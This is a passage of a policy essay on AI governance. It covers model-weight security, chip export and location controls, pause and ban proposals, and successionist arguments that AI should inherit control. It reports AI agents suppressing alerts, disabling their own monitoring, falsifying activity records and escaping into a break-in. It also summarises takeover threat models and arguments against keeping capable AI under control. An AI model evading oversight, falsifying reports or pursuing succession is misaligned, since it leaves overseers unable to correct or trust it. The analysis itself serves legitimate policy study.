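A security standard would have to limit how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 17 minutes over a connection of one gigabyte per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. Sending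 answers to customers takes far less capacity than copying the weights, because the answers are mostly text. The standard would also cover encryption, staff vetting and regular attempts by outside experts to break in.

Security for model weights would also have to treat the company's own models as possible intruders. According to California's complaint, OpenAI found internal agents that could suppress alerts and switch off their monitoring.

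American proposals mostly leave the details to developers. A draft House bill from June 2026 would make large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, according to Roll Call (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would require a "robust security programme". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI development, wants Congress to stop companies from training more powerful models until they fix their security. He thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, but cites no evidence.

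Even perfect security would not stop distillation, because a competitor can buy a model's answers as an ordinary customer.

### Why governments try to control chips

Chips are easier to control than weights because, unlike weights, they can't be copied for free. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computing power is suited to regulation: large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations. Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the specialised memory.

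Export controls rely on this concentration. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels and of the machines that make them. The controls apply at the point of sale, so by themselves they do not show where a chip goes afterwards, whether a smuggler has moved it through a third country, or whether a Chinese company is renting it over the internet.

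To control access to rented chips, cloud providers would verify who is behind each large order and what it is for, and track each customer's total use. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A provider could flag the run well before that point without reading the customer's data. But a customer could split the work among ten providers, each of which would see only about 7 million chip-hours, and the providers would have to share their records to notice. A 2023 executive order imposed identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

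Location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to answer a signal from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine near the server. It also doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

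The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed location checks for export-controlled chips. The Remote Access Security Act proposed extending export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats. Wiblin expects both parties would support stronger controls.

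The government has already used export law to restrict models as well as chips. Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The Straits Times is probably describing the same episode when it reports that Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Officials could therefore block a model without a law designed for that purpose. Export decisions are also largely exempt from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company has less protection than it would under the FRONTIER Act.

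### What chip controls could miss

Many chips are already untracked. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in about 290 days. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, smaller sites will be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose organisation works to reduce existential risks, conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of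 enforcement to fail.

Chips that measure their own use could help, but they are not ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

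Chip controls also do much less to limit the use of models that already exist. A group with stolen or published weights could run them on a cluster too small to stand out in satellite images or seem unusual to a cloud provider.

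## The case for a pause, and how it differs from tight regulation

Supporters of tight regulation would use chip controls, secure weights and approval to make frontier models safer to build and sell. Pause advocates would use many of the same tools to stop companies from building stronger models. These advocates include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and the campaign group PauseAI. Since September 2026, a bill in Congress has proposed much of what they want.

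### Why they want a halt

Pause advocates start from the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give the reasons in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can train a model to perform well without giving it the goal they intended, as with the system that learned to reach a location instead of a coin. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with goals nobody chose and to pursue them at humanity's expense. It would have reason to do so even without malice, because people use resources it could use and might try to switch it off.

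They also think the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Engineers normally make machines safer by studying accidents, but here safety methods would have to work on the first system strong enough to take over, without having been tested on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. If they are right, the comparison with aircraft counts against tight regulation, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes.

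The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against such a sharp divide. OpenAI's agents misbehaved badly while people could still stop them and investigate, so the world does get some warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones, and no experiment on today's models can settle whether they do.

Another argument for a pause is that risk accumulates when models are approved one by one. Suppose an authority approves only models with at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent and every model is at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% after 20 approvals (1 − 0.99^20) and 33% after 40. The authority could cap the total risk instead, but it would eventually have to refuse models no more dangerous than those it had already approved. Each approved model would also earn money for its developer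 to spend on the next.

### From the 2025 statement to a draft treaty

The 2025 superintelligence statement, which Tegmark urged his readers to sign, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Someone could sign the statement and still want companies to build weaker frontier models under licence.

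PauseAI wants a treaty that would halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Today's frontier models are already far beyond that level.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is the most detailed plan for a pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and bans research leading towards superintelligence. The coalition would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. People could keep using current AI that is safe.

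The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need about 290 days, and one of 10,000 chips only three days. Satellites may miss such clusters, so governments would need an inventory of chips.

Abecassis, a lead author of the draft, compares the coalition to the defensive military alliances that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. Such alliances required both sides to see the threat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

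### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt the development of advanced AI.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition used to be broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some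 models already on sale arguably met that description. The later wording is narrower, but it leaves open which humans are the standard, and a model could beat the average adult at most tasks long before it beat the best specialist at each one.

The temporary halt would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president could also prolong the halt by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

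After the halt, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics, but Stan writes that the official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A strict ban on systems that can deceive people might cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own activity in July.

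The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. That is twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

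Some AI company employees support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill remains in committee and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority in the next Congress. President Trump would probably veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

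### What each proposal allows, and what would end it

| Proposal | Allowed by default | Burden of proof | What ends the restriction | Must other countries join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection law, such as the FRONTIER Act | Building and selling | Government must show a danger | The order expires, or a court overturns it | No |
| Approval law | Building, but not selling | Developer must show that its model meets the standard | Approval of that model | No |
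| Sanders and Casar's halt | Systems below 10^25 operations | No developer can win an exception by proving safety | The department is staffed and has rules | No |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban | Chartered development short of superintelligence | No proof is enough | A new act of Congress | No, but the US must seek agreements |
| 2025 statement | Everything short of superintelligence | People who want to build it must convince scientists and the public | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
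| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Current safe AI and small training runs | People who want to resume must show that the risks have gone | Development can proceed without those risks | Yes, at least the US and China |

An approval law lets a developer end the restriction on its model by doing good enough safety work, whereas under Sanders and Casar's halt, even a developer with a perfect safety case would have to wait for the department.

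### When an approval law becomes a pause

An approval standard that no model can meet amounts to a full pause only if it covers training and internal use as well as release. Suppose a law required developers to show that a model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knew how to show this. No model could be sold. But if the law applied only to release, companies could keep training stronger models and using them internally. The July break-in began inside a company, and recursive self-improvement would happen there too.

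A pause can also turn into licensing. Once the halt in Sanders and Casar's bill ended, companies would apply for charters, submit plans and seek approval for each advanced model. The bill would create tight regulation with a halt at the start and a permanent ceiling. Tegmark's FDA-style standards would set no fixed ceiling. Two people who both ask for "approval" may disagree more than a licensing advocate and a pause advocate do, if one expects most models to pass and the other expects none to. They would then disagree mostly about whether examiners can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

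Conditional pauses lie between the two positions. A developer or a law specifies in advance the finding that would trigger a stop, and development continues until then. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI promising in 2025 to stop development if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic promising in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. In an August letter, Sanders demanded that all three keep their word, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). These promises are weak because each company decides whether its own condition has been met. If a regulator made that decision, a conditional pause would be a form of tight regulation.

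Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic also called in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. That option would require much of what a pause requires, such as a way to check that competitors had stopped, but would not commit anyone to pausing.

### Amodei's pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a slowdown, which he distinguishes from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps: placing evaluators inside each company, setting common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Some agreements between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

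He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the July break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

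Pacing is closer to tight regulation than to a pause because development continues by default. But the power he proposed in November, to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, could work as a conditional pause. If researchers went five years without finding adequate safeguards, a government that used this power strictly would have to block stronger models for that whole time.

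Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is another conditional pause, and again the company decides whether the condition is met.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to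 race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race, which is close to pacing.

Other critics doubt that companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. His point may favour a pause more than he allows, because a regulator could enforce a pause mainly by detecting large training runs, whereas a limit on the pace of progress would require it to measure how much better each model is than the last.

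### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

If companies kept buying chips during a halt, they could train a much larger model on the day it ended. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and the halt lasts T years:

size of the jump = g^T

If training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, the first run after a two-year halt could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the halt, developers would have trained and studied models of intermediate size first. Better training methods discovered during the halt would make the jump larger.

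A halt would probably also reduce demand for chips. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the jump after a two-year halt would be only 2.25-fold. A government could also restrict construction. In March, Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in force until Congress passes an AI safety law that expressly ends it. Or the authority could let the permitted size of training runs double every six months after the halt, which would spread a 16-fold increase over two years. This last remedy needs a regulator with continuing power over training runs, so anyone who relies on it wants tight regulation to follow the pause.

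### Would only careful developers stop?

A voluntary pause puts the companies that join it at a disadvantage. A national law would solve that problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The few people who voted in the LessWrong poll took the same view.

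How long one country could pause without being overtaken depends on its lead. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model trails closed models by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that the United States could pause for months in that field, but not for years. Theft and distillation would shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues' treaty would avoid this problem if China joined, but Beijing has shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times* calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a treaty that requires both countries to reveal where their chips are.

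### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he thinks the models of 2026 offer an almost endless supply of useful lessons.

This gives pause advocates an answer, but an awkward one for Yudkowsky and Soares. If lessons from today's models do not carry over to superintelligence, years of studying those models may not make superintelligence safe, and researchers would have to spend the pause on theory or on finding another way to build AI. If the lessons do carry over, the pause is easier to use, but there is less reason to expect the first failure to be fatal.

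Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, makes a case for restraint that depends less on this dispute. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he divides society's ability to handle the problem into progress on safety techniques, accurate evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. An accurate evaluation is useless if nobody will stop after a bad result, and stopping achieves little unless people use the time to improve safety techniques. Carlsmith also hopes that AI systems can do much of the safety research, which would make even a short delay more valuable. His argument supports building the capacity to stop, whether or not it is time to use it.

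A pause would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes Sanders and Casar's bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Part of the harm from a delay would fall on people who would have benefited from a treatment, and a longer pause would increase that harm.

### What the companies' pauses show

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which strengthens the case for acting early. At that rate, if a law took two years to pass, the models would by then have made about as much progress as they used to make in four. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and it does not show that progress will keep accelerating.

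OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause briefly. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access. On 18 August, it had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, so Sanders's office exaggerated when it said in early September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps. But these pauses lasted days or weeks and let OpenAI repair its own containment. Stopping for years until researchers solve alignment would be a much greater sacrifice, and no leading developer has tried it.

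Anthropic postponed a training run until January, but without seeing its internal plans, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose to delay or missed its schedule. This is one reason pacing would need evaluators inside the companies.

### Polls on rules, pauses and bans

American polls generally find more support for rules than for a halt. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, an April 2023 survey of about 2,400 adults by the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that 70% of the public wanted AI regulated by a body like the FDA, while 51% supported a pause on AI research. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, a view people can hold without wanting development to stop.

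Superintelligence seems to worry people more. A poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept a law requiring approval based on a demanding test, so it cannot show which policy the majority prefers. All three polls were taken before the July break-in, after which fears about AI safety reached a much wider public.

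## The case for succession, and how it differs from tight regulation

Pause advocates and supporters of tight regulation both want people to stay in charge of the future. A small group of researchers and technologists think AI will take charge instead, or should. Few of them have drafted laws, but their views bear on AI law because they question whether losing control to machines would be a disaster.

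### From Moravec to the worthy successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit both genes and a culture stored in books and computers, and machines increasingly do the work of maintaining that culture. Moravec argues that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer depend on human bodies. He foresees humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

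Moravec welcomed succession. According to Elon University, he said in 1995 that robots would continue the human line and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. In *Robot* (1999) he expected intelligent machines to "share our goals and values". The comparison with children depends heavily on machines sharing them, but developers cannot yet be sure what goals a model has learned.

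More recently, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, made the case in a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*. He called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urged people to embrace it with pride.

Early effective accelerationists, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, cared less about whether AI successors resembled humans. "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure," they wrote on a website that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?*. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for putting humans first. That story comes from other people's accounts, so it is weak evidence of what Page thinks.

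Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, is more selective. He is interested in a "worthy successor", which he describes in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* as a posthuman intelligence that would deserve to steer the future.

These writers draw on several separate arguments, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

### Would it happen anyway?

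In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable, in four steps:

- No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton considers all four steps certain. If each were only 80% likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41% chance of being true (0.8^4). The first step is the most doubtful. Countries that disagreed about much else agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals were much easier to give up than AI would be. The last step is plausible if the gap in intelligence is very large, but the most intelligent people rarely rule over others.

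Sutton predicts succession to AI or to humans who have used AI to augment themselves, and he gives no date. Someone who wants a 50-year pause, or who hopes people will gradually improve their own minds, could therefore accept his conclusion.

An outcome can be bad even if it is certain. Death is certain, but doctors still try to postpone it. Sutton accepts that some forms of succession would be worse than others, which gives people a reason to influence which AI takes over and on what terms. Patel agreed with all four steps and pressed this point. He said Russians in the early 1900s had good reason to want change but should have asked what kind before supporting a revolution.

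Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures and has a different account of how succession could happen. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which he says gives only his own views, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to step aside. When enough companies do the same, people lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should.

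Ball wants to prevent this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry accept the outcome because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. As with safety precautions, a law that bound all domestic companies would ease the competitive pressure among them, but not the pressure from companies abroad.

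### Does being human matter?

Successionists argue that a being's moral importance depends on whether it can feel, think and care about things, and that its species is only a biological fact. On this view, if an AI could do all of these, ignoring its interests because it runs on silicon would be a prejudice. Sutton adds that people should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first.

The argument supports giving weight to such an AI's interests, but not making way for it. A family has no duty to give its house to a more talented family, even though both matter equally. People who are alive now would also lose something if AI displaced them, while it is hard to see who is wronged when a developer decides not to create a new mind.

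Kinship doesn't settle the matter in AI's favour either, because what a successor would do matters more than whether people call it family. Sutton told Patel that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing it power.

Ball defends the opposite view, which he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people's history of building society and civilisation justifies their continued control. The article shares his conclusion but criticises him for saying too little about what makes human life valuable. History is a weak justification, since many deposed rulers could have appealed to it too. A stronger reason is that people have an interest in governing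 themselves, which would apply equally to any thinking beings who had to live under someone else's power, whatever their species.

### Could AI minds hold more value?

Some successionists think AI could make the future much better than people ever would. Moravec expected a far greater diversity of minds than life on Earth has produced. In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees similarly says that wasting the chance of a vastly more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species.

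As the title of that episode suggests, the argument depends on whether AI has experiences. A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing might contain no more value than an empty one. It also depends on what the machines care about, because conscious beings can spend their lives on something pointless or cruel. A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Let a future that people control be worth 1:

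expected value of succession = c × g × V

Here c is the chance that the AI has experiences, g is the chance that it then lives well and pursues worthwhile things, and V is the value of that outcome as a multiple of the human future's value. If c is 20% and g is 10%, succession is worth 2 when V is 100, which looks like a good bet, but only 0.2 when V is 10, which looks like a terrible one. Nobody can measure V, so a supporter of succession can justify almost any risk by choosing a large enough number. The formula also counts a bad AI future as worth nothing, which favors succession, because a future full of suffering would be worse than nothing.

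On these assumptions, a successionist should be patient. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of it. If research during that century doubled the chance that the AI lived well, it would double the expected value of succession. Haste makes sense only if something is likely to prevent succession in the meantime, such as a war that destroys civilisation.

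The argument also doesn't show that AI has to replace anyone. Space is large, and AI could fill most of it while people kept the Earth. A successionist who objects to leaving humans even the Earth needs a further reason.

The writer Erik Hoel objects to judging the future by intelligence or diversity alone. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* he asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. If it could not, he thinks, families, lovers and enemies must have changed so much that the result would be a horror. Sutton would probably call this entitlement. But people can only judge by standards of value that people have developed, and a successionist who says that AI minds would be better is using one of those too.

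### Is it wrong to control a capable mind?

Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He warned that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. He favors an approach close to the opposite of tight regulation. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he would rather see "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit.

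The moral part of the argument requires that AI systems have interests and that control frustrates them. Moravec welcomed succession but did not accept the second claim. He wrote in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that people should have few qualms about keeping even vastly superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. Some people will think it is as bad to manufacture a contented servant as to enslave an unwilling one, but they can avoid that wrong by not building such minds, which pause advocates want for other reasons.

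Control can be justified even when it harms the one controlled. Governments quarantine people who may carry a deadly disease, although those people have full rights and have done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a regulator could restrict an AI with interests of its own while examiners checked whether it was safe, provided the restriction had limits and someone reviewed it.

Sutton's practical warning about conflict may count against his own proposal. Mutual benefit prevents conflict when each side has something the other needs. If AI systems needed nothing from people, cooperation would depend on the systems' goodwill.

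People can care about AI welfare without wanting AI to take over. In thezvi's *AI #189*, Mowshowitz, who opposes handing control to AI, calls model welfare an important issue. Laws against cruelty protect animals without giving them a vote. A law could likewise forbid developers from causing a model needless distress without letting the model decide whether it goes on sale.

### Why the idea might spread even if it is wrong

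In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of succession. AI's progress and dangers are painful to think about, and a story in which humanity's replacement is heroic, desirable or at least inevitable relieves that pain. Kulveit therefore expects such stories to spread whether or not they are true.

Sutton has an equally unflattering explanation of his opponents. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that ...". Either explanation may be right about some people, but a belief can be comforting or profitable and still be true. Kulveit's account is most useful as a reason for successionists to check their premises with extra care, particularly if they conclude both that AI will replace humanity and that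 this is good.

### Any successor, a worthy one, or a limited handover

"Handing over to AI" can mean very different things. The early accelerationists came close to welcoming any successor that was capable enough. Faggella would welcome only one that deserved the role. Others would let AI make particular decisions, such as how to drive a car, because people had agreed to it and could change their minds. Under this last view, people would still control which decisions AI makes, so it is not succession.

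| | Tight regulation | Any successor | Only a worthy successor | Limited handover by consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first | People's | The most capable minds' | Those of any mind with a valuable life | People's |
| Human control | An aim | An obstacle | Useful until a worthy successor exists | Kept over which decisions AI makes |
| What a regulator should test | Whether a model could kill many people or escape control | Nothing, or only capability | Whether a model has experiences, and what it values | Whether AI decides better, and whether people can take the decision back |

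Someone who wants a worthy successor has reason to support tight regulation for now. Supporters of both positions consider a reckless or indifferent superintelligence a failure, and both groups need to know what a model values. They would disagree about what to do with a model that passed every safety test and that examiners also judged wiser than people. A supporter of tight regulation would let it be sold as a product, while Faggella might want to give it power.

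Testing whether an AI is worthy of succeeding humans would be much harder than testing whether it is dangerous. Examiners can check whether a model breaks into a network, but scientists have no accepted test for whether it feels anything. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has them. If people handed control to a successor that turned out to feel nothing, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake.

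Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, but he did not say whose agreement would be enough. If everyone on Earth had to agree, succession would never happen. If a majority could decide, it would impose the change on the rest. If each person or company chose separately, competition could push them all into an outcome few wanted, as in Ball's example.

### Successionists who want rules

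Moravec's 1993 essay proposes stricter rules than most bills now before legislators. He expected fully automated companies to produce nearly everything by about 2050, and he wanted human voters to tax them heavily and live on the proceeds. Engineers would build the law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into the companies' software so that they would not be inclined to cheat. Other clauses would make law-abiding companies band together against any that went rogue, and limit the powers that companies could sell to people.

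He also thought freely growing superintelligence was "too dangerous for Earth". People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote, and leave the planet.

But Moravec did not expect this protection to last. In space, he wrote, companies that had lost their human customers would rewrite themselves, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. He expected the beings there to absorb those that failed to keep up, possibly including people who stayed on Earth too long. Moravec would therefore regulate the handover without preventing it, whereas supporters of tight regulation want people to keep the power to refuse it.

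More recent writers also leave room for caution. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella wants "the right amount" of AI regulation, a phrase broad enough for almost anyone to accept. On Faggella's podcast, Joe Carlsmith, who argues for building the capacity to hold back AI development, proposed a different kind of successor, summed up in Faggella's title *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. One reader of *Alignment and Succession*, a post critical of successionism, thought it wrong to rule out every form of succession today but urged great care before any irreversible change.

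### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began arguing publicly about handing society over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to Nash in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*.

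Neither man named Anthropic, but Axios did on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

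Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years, and that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report.

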